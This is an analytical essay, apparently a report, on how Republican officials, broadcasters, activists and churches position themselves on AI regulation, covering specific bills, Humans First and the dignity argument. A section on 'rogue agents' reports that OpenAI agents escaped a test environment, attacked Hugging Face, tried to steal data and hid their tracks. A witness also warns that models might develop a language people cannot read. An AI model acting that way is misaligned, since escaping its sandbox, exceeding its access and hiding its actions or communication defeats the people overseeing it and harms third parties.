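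The bill could lead to stricter rules later. Within 360 days of it becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would have to recommend standards and requirements for certification and licensing, propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest a new agency if one seemed necessary. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

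The bill explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that could modify itself to escape human control, and the program would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems might "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". A Republican senator raising the nationalization of AI companies contradicts the prediction that views on AI sort uniformly by party.

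The same bill also reflects many populist worries. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes damage to "healthy labor markets" as well as loss of control and attacks by foreign enemies. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that behaves contrary to its programming, which would cover many ordinary faults. Senator Josh Hawley and his allies stressed different parts of the bill. His office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presented it as a way to protect national security, civil liberties and workers. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, an announcement from an advocacy group that supports AI rules, put weaponization and loss of control first.

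By June 2026, the bill had not moved from the Senate Commerce Committee since the day Hawley introduced it, according to LegisLetter's legislative tracker, *S. 2938*. Of the committee's 28 members, only Blackburn had cosponsored it, so the lack of support extended to every Democrat as well as the other 14 Republicans. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to back the bill on 30 September 2026, at the end of a month of renewed pressure for a vote.

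### Chatbots and electricity bills

Hawley told Axios that talking to parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act. His GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18. It would also forbid any chatbot to push explicit material on minors or encourage them to harm themselves, and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself, was among the parents who testified for the bill. She said a chatbot had groomed him and falsely claimed to be a psychotherapist.

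The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*. He demanded that Thune, the Republican leader, call a full Senate vote, and threatened to force one. Katie Britt of Alabama, the bill's leading Republican cosponsor, also asked the leaders of both parties for a full Senate vote, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate added the bill to its list of pending business on 11 May, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*, and a House version went to two committees on the day of the Senate committee's vote.

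Hawley also worked with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on the AI LEAD Act, introduced the same week as the testing bill. The act would treat AI systems as products, so a person harmed by one could sue its maker in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared this to a parent suing over a broken toy car.

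In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal turned to electricity with the GRID Act, which would require data centers to bring their own power supply, so that they don't raise other customers' bills, and to disclose their current and expected use of power and water. Hawley has little disagreement with Trump on this subject. He told Axios that he had discussed electricity costs with the president and appreciated his position. When Senate Democrats blocked a bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, to make technology companies pay for the power their data centers need, Trump said he would have signed it, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A Republican who votes for such a bill restrains AI companies without defying Trump, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the party's dissenters can resist him.

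### Rogue agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 葉 (2026) wrote in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they had tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

Hawley announced an investigation in a 9 September letter to Sam Altman, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026). He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", complained that it had removed important details from its published account, and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

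The letter contains Hawley's most direct reference to extinction. He told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also promised to look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", as quoted in Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley was reporting other people's alarm and gave no odds of his own, but a senator who thought such warnings were "doomer" nonsense would hardly make them part of an official investigation. Democrats were asking similar questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes a separate request from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.

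The hearing followed on 30 September, a day after Trump and the AI companies announced their "morally binding" accord. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said its invitation had arrived only the Friday before. The witnesses included several people who study catastrophic risk professionally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the senators that AI companies were racing to automate their own research, and he urged the government to slow that race by steering computing power away from it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that people cannot read.

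Hawley talked about hospitals and banks. He called AI agents "a product" and said that if a recklessly made one crashes an emergency room, its makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party, and remarks by the other Republicans on his subcommittee supported that assessment. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa emphasized the race with China. Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley, asking about fraud, harm to children and how companies should report incidents. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. This pattern roughly matches the average prediction, though one subcommittee is a tiny sample.

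Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A person who runs an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

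The bill deals with a real gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind. The bill would do much less to protect against a catastrophe, because liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. The testing bill suits that danger better because it applies before release.

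### The data center moratorium and the count of cosponsors

Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 elections. The following week, Hawley urged his colleagues to pass several measures in the six weeks before Democrats took over, including a temporary nationwide halt to data center construction. Bolt (2026) reported his proposal in *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium*, published on Townhall, a conservative website.

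Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already sponsored a House bill for the idea with support from other Democrats, and Sanders backed it in the Senate. Hawley's nearest Republican ally was Roger Marshall of Kansas, who had said in July that he would support local moratoriums. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, agreed with Hawley that consumers should not pay for data centers, but called a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". He added that many politicians who want to hold the companies accountable would not vote to stop construction.

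A long national halt on new data centers would probably slow advanced AI more than anything else Hawley has proposed, because AI companies need them to train and run larger models. But he has argued for limits on data centers mainly because of electricity bills.

Senator Josh Hawley's main AI bills since September 2025 all have a Democratic partner, and only one has attracted more than one other Republican. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office, and FastDemocracy's later *GUARD Act* page list the GUARD Act's cosponsors.

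| Bill | Republicans | Democrats | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blackburn | Blumenthal | In the Commerce Committee as of June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Hawley | Durbin | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Britt, Cotton, Lankford, Lee | Blumenthal, Cortez Masto, Gallego, Hassan, Kaine, Kelly, Murphy, Warner, Welch | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate since May 2026 |
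| GRID Act | Hawley | Blumenthal | Introduced February 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley | Murphy | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |

Hawley introduced the bills in the first and third rows within a month of each other, which makes them useful to compare. Four Republicans cosponsored the GUARD Act, which is meant to protect children from chatbots, and nobody on the committee voted against it. Blackburn was the only Republican to cosponsor his bill requiring companies to submit to tests for loss of control, and she took nearly six months to do so. Some of the difference must come from the testing bill's heavier demands, including access to a company's most valuable secrets. Even so, Republican votes for the GUARD Act are poor evidence that Republicans would support rules aimed at preventing catastrophe.

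From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the Senate floor. That may help Hawley, who has found more partners among them than in his own party, though Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

### Blackburn's bills

Blackburn's best-known technology bill is the Kids Online Safety Act, which she wrote with Blumenthal and which would make online platforms responsible for protecting minors from certain harms. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the House had passed its own package in June. The two chambers have to settle their differences before anything becomes law, which may be difficult because several senators have called the House version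 "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Blackburn also sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which she introduced in 2024 and again in 2025 with the Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar. It would give people a legal right over AI copies of their voice and appearance, which matters a good deal to the musicians of Nashville, in her home state. Neither this bill nor the Kids Online Safety Act addresses catastrophic AI risk, such as a company building a system it does not know how to control.

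Senator Marsha Blackburn's interest in testing AI goes back almost as far as Hawley's. In November 2023 she introduced the TEST AI Act with two other Republicans, Jim Risch and Thune, and two Democrats, Durbin and Ben Ray Luján. Her office, in *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), described the bill's purpose as improving the government's ability to test AI systems, and promised that it would "drive innovation" as well as protect Americans. A supporter of light regulation could comfortably vote for that. Trump's AI Action Plan later recommended federal testing too.

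The best evidence that Blackburn takes catastrophic risk seriously is that she cosponsored S. 2938, on 19 March 2026 according to PolicyRisk. This commits her, at least on paper, to mandatory testing for loss of control and to the clause about nationalization. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered, because she chairs a subcommittee of the committee that holds it, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. The bill had not advanced by June. Cosponsoring a stalled bill requires very little of a senator, so this is weaker evidence than years of sponsoring such bills would be.

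Senator Marsha Blackburn's own federal AI bill is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Part of the acronym stands for "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so the bill aims to replace at least some state AI laws with a single federal standard. That does not by itself make it deregulatory, because a federal law can override weaker state rules with stronger ones. Blackburn's office collected endorsements in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. In one, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's provisions on "model evaluation, accountability, and workforce impact", but he called them a starting point for negotiation, which suggests he expected more. Another endorsement came from a group concerned with creators' control over their work, the cause behind the NO FAKES Act.

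Some of Blackburn's work therefore concerns catastrophic risk, though more of it concerns children and performers. She probably named the bill after Trump so that she could seek new duties for AI companies without appearing to break with him. If the tactic worked, Republicans could fall in line behind the president, as Rosenblatt expected, and still regulate AI. So far Trump has preferred the voluntary accord.

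### Hawley and 2028

Axios calls Hawley a potential presidential contender for 2028 who is "positioning himself as a key anti-AI voice". In 2026 he gave the opening speech at an American Compass gala for about 500 people. American Compass is a populist think tank close to Vance, who would be a likely rival if Hawley ran. It later recommended an article that said Hawley saw AI as "a binary choice for the GOP".

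Hawley's hostility to technology companies began before the public turned against AI, which suggests he was not merely following fashion. In a July 2019 speech at the National Conservatism Conference, he was already setting a cosmopolitan elite against "the great American middle" (Hawley, 2019). He published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. He also wrote the law that banned TikTok from government devices, which Masnick, Szoka and Bode discuss on the technology site Techdirt. The 2023 licensing proposal came before AI had hurt Republicans in any election, and before any large AI super PAC existed to reward or punish him.

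This record shows that Hawley was not a late convert, though he may still have been motivated by ambition. He may have decided by 2019 that attacking Silicon Valley was a good way to lead the populist right, then extended the attack to AI when it became prominent. His emphasis has also followed the news, from journalists' copyright in 2024 to chatbots in 2025, then rogue agents in September 2026 and data centers a week after the midterms. Most legislators work this way because other senators are more likely to listen when events draw attention to an issue.

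S. 2938, which would create a classified testing program at the Energy Department, is the hardest item to explain as campaigning. When Hawley told Axios which populist causes Republicans should rally around, he named electricity bills and children's safety, and the program would be of little use in a campaign on either. Senators also had less to gain from talking about superintelligence when he introduced the bill, a year before the warnings of September 2026.

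Hawley's political risk is smaller than it might appear. Missouri re-elected him in November 2024, so he won't face its voters again until 2030, after Trump has left office. That protects him from the primary challenge an ordinary Republican might fear. He would be at more risk in a presidential campaign, because he would need the votes of people who like Trump.

Hawley's motive doesn't matter for the uniform prediction, which was about the positions Republican officials would take. He has pressed for binding limits on AI companies since 2023. If he is doing so out of political calculation, that may be even stronger evidence against the prediction, because it means that an ambitious Republican expects primary voters to reward attacks on AI.

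A senator's motive affects whether the position lasts. One who believes that AI could escape human control has reason to keep saying so even when it loses him support. One who is looking for an issue could drop this one if Trump's supporters turned against it or electricity prices fell. Hawley's record suggests that he would keep attacking technology companies in either case, but it is less clear that he would keep asking for tests of whether their systems could escape human control.

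## Populist broadcasters and activists

Some of the loudest critics of AI on the right hold no office, and a few have asked for more than Hawley has. Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Other hosts with large conservative audiences think the country must build AI faster than China does, though one of them, Glenn Beck, also signed the call.

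### Bannon and Allen

Bannon directs most of his anger at the people who build AI. In a New York Times interview quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, he described Musk as "most aggressive about Homo sapiens 1.0 and Homo sapiens 2.0", meaning the humans who exist now and the enhanced ones who would replace them. He thinks technology billionaires want people to merge with machines, and that their rule would return society to feudalism. Hawley made much the same charge in his 2025 speech on transhumanism. Bannon also claims these men are "all lefties", which is a strange description of Musk and Andreessen but lets a loyal Trump supporter attack them without attacking the right.

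Bannon also told Axios in May 2025 that AI would wipe out the entry-level office and technology jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and he predicted that the job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. He had already called the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, a "scam".

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who became *War Room*'s writer on technology, combined the two complaints. He told a hard-right crowd in Dallas on 9 September 2026 that data centers were an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith, *AI loses a Dallas debate*, 2026). He apparently meant the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

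The event was at Forum, where the new right debates the issues that divide it. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the software company Palantir, appeared with Allen. Smith presented the outcome as a loss for AI. People who attend a policy debate on a Wednesday night are not typical Republicans, so the loss is poor evidence about voters. It is better evidence about activists, who tend to adopt a party's positions before voters do.

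Allen's main objection to AI is religious. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that building it is among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake, because its makers want to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". Allen calls himself a heterodox Christian, but he thinks a committed atheist should be disturbed too. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book about AI, *Dark Aeon*.

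Allen, one of the right's most committed opponents of AI, does not expect it to wipe people out. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the warnings of "doomers" never convinced him, but that he considered them compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated. He uses the word "doomer" roughly as the industry does and still works with the people it describes.

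### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The best-known signers from the American right were Bannon and Beck, the founder of the conservative outlet TheBlaze.

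The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how a ban would bind a Chinese laboratory, and signing it did not commit Bannon and Beck to any particular law. Its demand is still stricter than Hawley's testing bill. The uniform prediction was about Republican officials, so two broadcasters cannot refute it, but they did sign a demand that the administration's allies would call pure doomerism.

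According to Attack of the Fanboy, both men also signed the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader document published in March. Other signers included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the declaration contains 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that AI companies should be accountable. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it, as did labor unions and Progressive Democrats of America. Principles this broad are easier to sign than a prohibition, which probably explains some of the political range of its supporters.

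The Future of Life Institute (2026) also announced that it would spend up to $8 million on advertisements making the argument to voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate races that year.

### Beck, Carlson and Greene

Despite his signature, Beck does not oppose the AI industry. "If you are just against the data centers, I can't help you," he told listeners in June 2026, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*. He asked people who objected to a data center in their county how they would feel about their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI. A person can consistently want America to have the most computing power and want everyone to stop short of superintelligence, but the same data centers could be used to train a superintelligence, and Beck's argument about China gives an American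 company a reason not to stop.

Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, is more hostile. In May 2026 he criticized Trump for encouraging data centers, which Carlson believes will help the government spy on Americans. He also complained that nobody had seriously tried to explain how AI would benefit ordinary people. He said the developers' own message was that AI would end human autonomy, jobs and the economy, leaving "a slave state run by machines". He proposed no policy in either remark, so it is hard to say what a Republican who agreed with him would want from Congress.

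In June 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted on X that she had voted for Trump's budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium on state AI laws. In the post, which Woolf quotes, she said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium, called it a violation of states' rights, and said she would have voted no had she known. She added that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Because the admission was embarrassing, the post is more convincing evidence of her opposition than a speech would have been. But she left Congress in January 2026 after falling out with Trump, mainly over the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and lost whatever influence she had on House Republicans.

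### Humans First

Humans First has tried harder than any other group on the right to turn the anger that broadcasters stir up about AI into demands. It began in the AI safety movement, and Transformer gives the fullest account of its origins. In 2025, Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. He says they began discussing a new group that summer. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in California in January 2026, and the center lent it money, to be repaid from donations.

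Humans First opened to the public in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right wing. At a New York meeting that month, Allen represented MAGA conservatives, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. The experiment ended a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives", and its left wing began forming a separate organization. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit.

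The new chair, Amy Kremer, had led the right wing. She helped organize the Tea Party, the populist movement that began in 2009, and later founded several groups supporting Trump. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former Tea Party organizer, recommended her when the center's staff asked who could lead conservatives. She has said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults kill themselves.

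Kremer explained the split by saying that left and right use different words and that neither side's supporters would trust a group tied to the other. Transformer thinks attacks from conservatives close to Trump also played a significant part. Either way, people who agreed about AI could not stay in one organization because they disagreed about Trump. The split wouldn't be sorting by Fiorina's definition, since neither side changed its position on AI. But it suggests that party loyalty can divide campaigners who still agree about AI, which would make it easier for their views to diverge later.

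The group has asked for several things in a short time:

- In early 2026 it supported an "AI Bill of Rights" proposed by Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, according to Spitfire News.
- On 18 May it published a letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asking the president to make government review compulsory for the most powerful AI models before release.
- In the summer it organized protests against data centers, and it planned a bus tour for September.
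- In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions, as Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported.

The letter was the most ambitious of these. It accused the country of letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to show the government their most advanced models early, so the letter's proposal would mainly have made this mandatory. Three days later, Trump balked at signing even a voluntary version. When he signed a weaker one in June, Kremer called it a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. That overstates the result, because the order left out the letter's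 central demand.

The measures in the October platform are easier for Trump to accept. His administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and raised the H-1B visa fee to $100,000 the year before. Export controls and visa limits may hurt AI companies, but they don't restrict what an American company can build at home.

### The fight over who paid

Kremer's critics on the right say Humans First is astroturf, a campaign that hides its backers behind apparent grassroots support. Jordan Schachtel, in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, called it "a censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised for conservatives. Berrien, in the conservative Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA?*, accused it of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up its protests. Sacks dismissed it as a "censorship power play".

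The critics are right about the group's origins. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years and that Humans First had taken nothing from him. But she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid its loan from the center, and she would not disclose the amount. Transformer's main funder is also Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name.

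The anger may still be real. At a Humans First protest in New Jersey in July, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a local data center. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Those interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name, and a local organizer learned of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day.

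Humans First was an attempt to solve the problem Rosenblatt had described, by recruiting someone who could talk to Republicans. If it succeeds, the forecasters will have been wrong partly because people who shared their fear acted on it. Its success would not show that the right would have come around without help.

### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke back to back at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington. Trump had called existential fears about AI "a hoax" the day before, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Sanders warned that an AI smarter than people would escape human control, possibly with catastrophic results. Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk", and spoke of the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside".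 This was closer to a warning about catastrophe than to his usual attacks on billionaires, though he made those too. He accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risk, through bailouts if necessary, while they kept the profits.

The two men wanted different remedies. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, and he was about to introduce a bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with a complete ban on chip sales to China, and then regulate it at home (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

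The two plans conflict, because Beijing is less likely to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to cut off its technology. Bannon's plan has a political advantage with Republicans who believe, as Mike Johnson argued that same day, that America would lose the race if it stopped developing AI. They may accept limits at home more readily if China is falling behind. Bannon prefers executive action because he expects legislation to be slow and complicated, but that leaves the decision to Trump, who thinks the danger is a hoax. A later president could also revoke any order Trump signed, as Trump did with Biden's.

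### A divided right-wing media

Media Matters is a liberal watchdog that exists largely to criticize conservative outlets, and it has an interest in showing them at odds. Its study of AI coverage collected dated remarks from shows and podcasts between April and June 2026. The critics of AI it quotes include 12 named people, and the supporters include nine. Those numbers don't measure the balance of opinion, because Media Matters gives no rule for choosing the shows and does not weight them by audience. But the quotations are specific enough to establish that conservative broadcasters are divided over AI, sometimes within the same outlet.

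| Outlet | Critic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| The Daily Wire | Matt Walsh: beating China is worthless if it brings mass unemployment and surveillance | Ben Shapiro: AI will raise productivity and bring prices down |
| Fox News | Mollie Hemingway: graduates who boo speakers praising AI have understandable fears about jobs | Greg Gutfeld: AI will create as many jobs as it removes |
| PBD Podcast | Tom Ellsworth: data centers deserve their bad reputation | Adam Sosnick: data centers are good for society, and neighbors bothered by noise might have to move |

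Candace Owens urged listeners to "cause an uproar" over data centers near them, and the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones told his audience that "globalists" were using AI to replace them. Megyn Kelly said she was "very worried" and wanted more discussion of the threat to human life. By contrast, Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI under Trump, called environmental criticism of data centers "an op". He conceded that the centers were unpopular but thought China left the United States no choice. Joe Rogan suggested that AI could find fraud and waste in federal spending.

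Media Matters' lists of AI supporters and critics combine views on separate questions. Beck is counted as a supporter because of his position on data centers, although he had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya is counted as a critic because he sees no evidence that AI has raised big companies' profit margins, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI will be too powerful. Among the 12 critics, only Kelly mentioned a threat to human life.

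### Do they compete with the president's cue?

Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think, and that while Trump presents technology billionaires as the good guys, Greene, Blackburn and others "counter-signal" him. His account fits the theory of elite cues well, but it is one activist's opinion about how voters behave.

Most of these figures also try not to make their followers choose between Trump and their cause. Kremer says that her campaign is "really not about President Trump" and that lawmakers should do their jobs. The signers of her group's letter presented themselves as his loyal allies, and Bannon wants Trump to be the one who acts. A *War Room* listener could easily conclude that Trump means well and has bad advisers. On Levendusky's account, this message is still enough to blur the party's cue and slow sorting among Republican voters, but it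 gives them little reason to oppose Trump if he insists, as he did in September. Carlson criticizes the president openly, so people who have taken a rival cue are more likely to be found in his audience.

Bannon's influence on politicians is easier to see. When he and others complained to Blackburn's office in mid-2025, her compromise on the moratorium on state AI laws collapsed. She may have believed, perhaps wrongly, that his listeners would follow him.

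Researchers could test whether these hosts influence their audiences' views on AI by interviewing the same Republicans before and after a host takes up the subject, then comparing regular listeners with similar people who don't listen. A single poll would not be enough, because people who already distrust technology companies have more reason to choose *War Room*. An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could show Republicans the same proposal for compulsory AI testing, telling some that Bannon supports it, some that Trump opposes it, and others both. The last group matters most because it would show whom people follow when Bannon and Trump disagree.

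No published study appears to have done either for these hosts and AI. The existing evidence is weak, and some of it suggests that the audience's concern came first. In 2023, before Humans First existed, Republicans told pollsters that they were worried about AI, and Kremer has said that she feels good about raising money because polls show the public is already with her.

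## Religious conservatives

Joe Allen is one of many people who object to AI on religious grounds. Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, before Republican leaders had taken a clear side on regulation. Evangelical pastors, Catholic bishops and Christian family-policy groups have since asked the government for limits. Most of them base their case on beliefs about what a human being is, and only some worry that AI could kill everyone.

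### The argument from human dignity

Different writers put it differently, but the argument usually has this form:

1. God gave human beings a dignity that no machine can have.
2. Some AI projects aim to replace human beings or remake them.
3. Government may limit projects that attack human dignity.
4. Government may therefore limit those AI projects.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, set out the first premise most carefully. In its resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, it bases human worth on the image of God and describes that worth as "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". This matters more as machines improve, because if people were valuable for reasoning better than anything else on Earth, a machine that reasoned better still would be more valuable than they are. Baptists don't face that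 problem, and neither do secular believers in human rights, who think a newborn and a mathematician have the same rights.

Even if dignity comes from God and no machine can take it away, AI is still a threat, according to the resolution, because companies can treat people as if they had none, for example by building products merely for profit at the cost of "our fellow image bearers".

The second premise is aimed at transhumanism, which Hawley attacked at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. Rachel Bovard, who organized the conference, opened it by saying "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", WORLD reported. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attributed the dispute to different ideas of human nature. He said in Mitchell's (2026) *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* that people who think human nature is material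 and "ultimately programmable" will have a different idea of a good life from people who believe in a soul.

This premise is true of some people who build AI, but it supports less regulation than it may seem to. A program that reads X-rays isn't an attempt to replace the human race, even if the founder of the company that makes it hopes to live forever. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass argued similarly in WORLD that a conservative can denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology, which people can still steer.

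Free-market Republicans are most likely to reject the third premise. They can agree that an AI girlfriend degrades the man who pays for it and still think the government should not intervene. Religious conservatives also have reason to distrust government power, since they have spent decades defending churches and parents against it. Legal limits are easiest to justify for children, because nearly everyone accepts that the law may protect them from things adults are free to choose. That is probably one reason the religious lobby has focused so much of its effort on them.

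### Where it meets the fear of catastrophe

The argument about catastrophic risk depends on a failure of control, but the dignity argument applies even to a system that works perfectly. A companion chatbot that never malfunctions could still take the place of a teenager's friends. Someone who rejects the dignity argument because they think humans are just clever animals still has every reason to fear extinction. The remedies also differ, since an age limit on chatbots won't prevent a loss of control, and testing for loss of control won't help the teenager.

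Theology can even make human extinction from AI seem impossible. The Southern Baptist resolution ends by confessing that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way" and that no technology can usurp his power. But the confession doesn't rule out a disaster that kills a billion people, and Christians who trust in providence still take precautions against fire.

The two arguments overlap most on machines that would surpass their makers. A safety researcher may think such a machine impossible to control, and a theologian may also consider it an idol. A Vatican document of January 2025, quoted in Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, says that substituting "an artifact of human making" for God is idolatry. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who spoke at the 2025 conference, made both charges, calling AI developers betrayers of the human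 species and "apostates to our faith".

Some Christian writers also responded to the September 2026 warnings. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reports that two Catholic experts on AI said the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding. The evangelical writer Russell Moore asked in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026) why no one cared that leading executives agreed their systems were almost beyond human control. Moore once ran the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, and Christianity Today (2019) quoted him as saying that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. But he has criticized Trump since 2016, so his alarm is weak evidence about Christians who support the president.

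### What the churches have asked for

Evangelicals took up AI early. In 2019 the Southern Baptist policy arm released a statement of principles on AI with more than 70 signers, which its 2025 guide to AI describes as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The convention's delegates, called messengers, overwhelmingly approved the 2023 resolution at their annual meeting that June, according to The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). The resolution calls on government and industry leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care, but it names no rule for them to adopt. In June 2026 the messengers passed a resolution on the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology, according to Baptist Messenger (2026).

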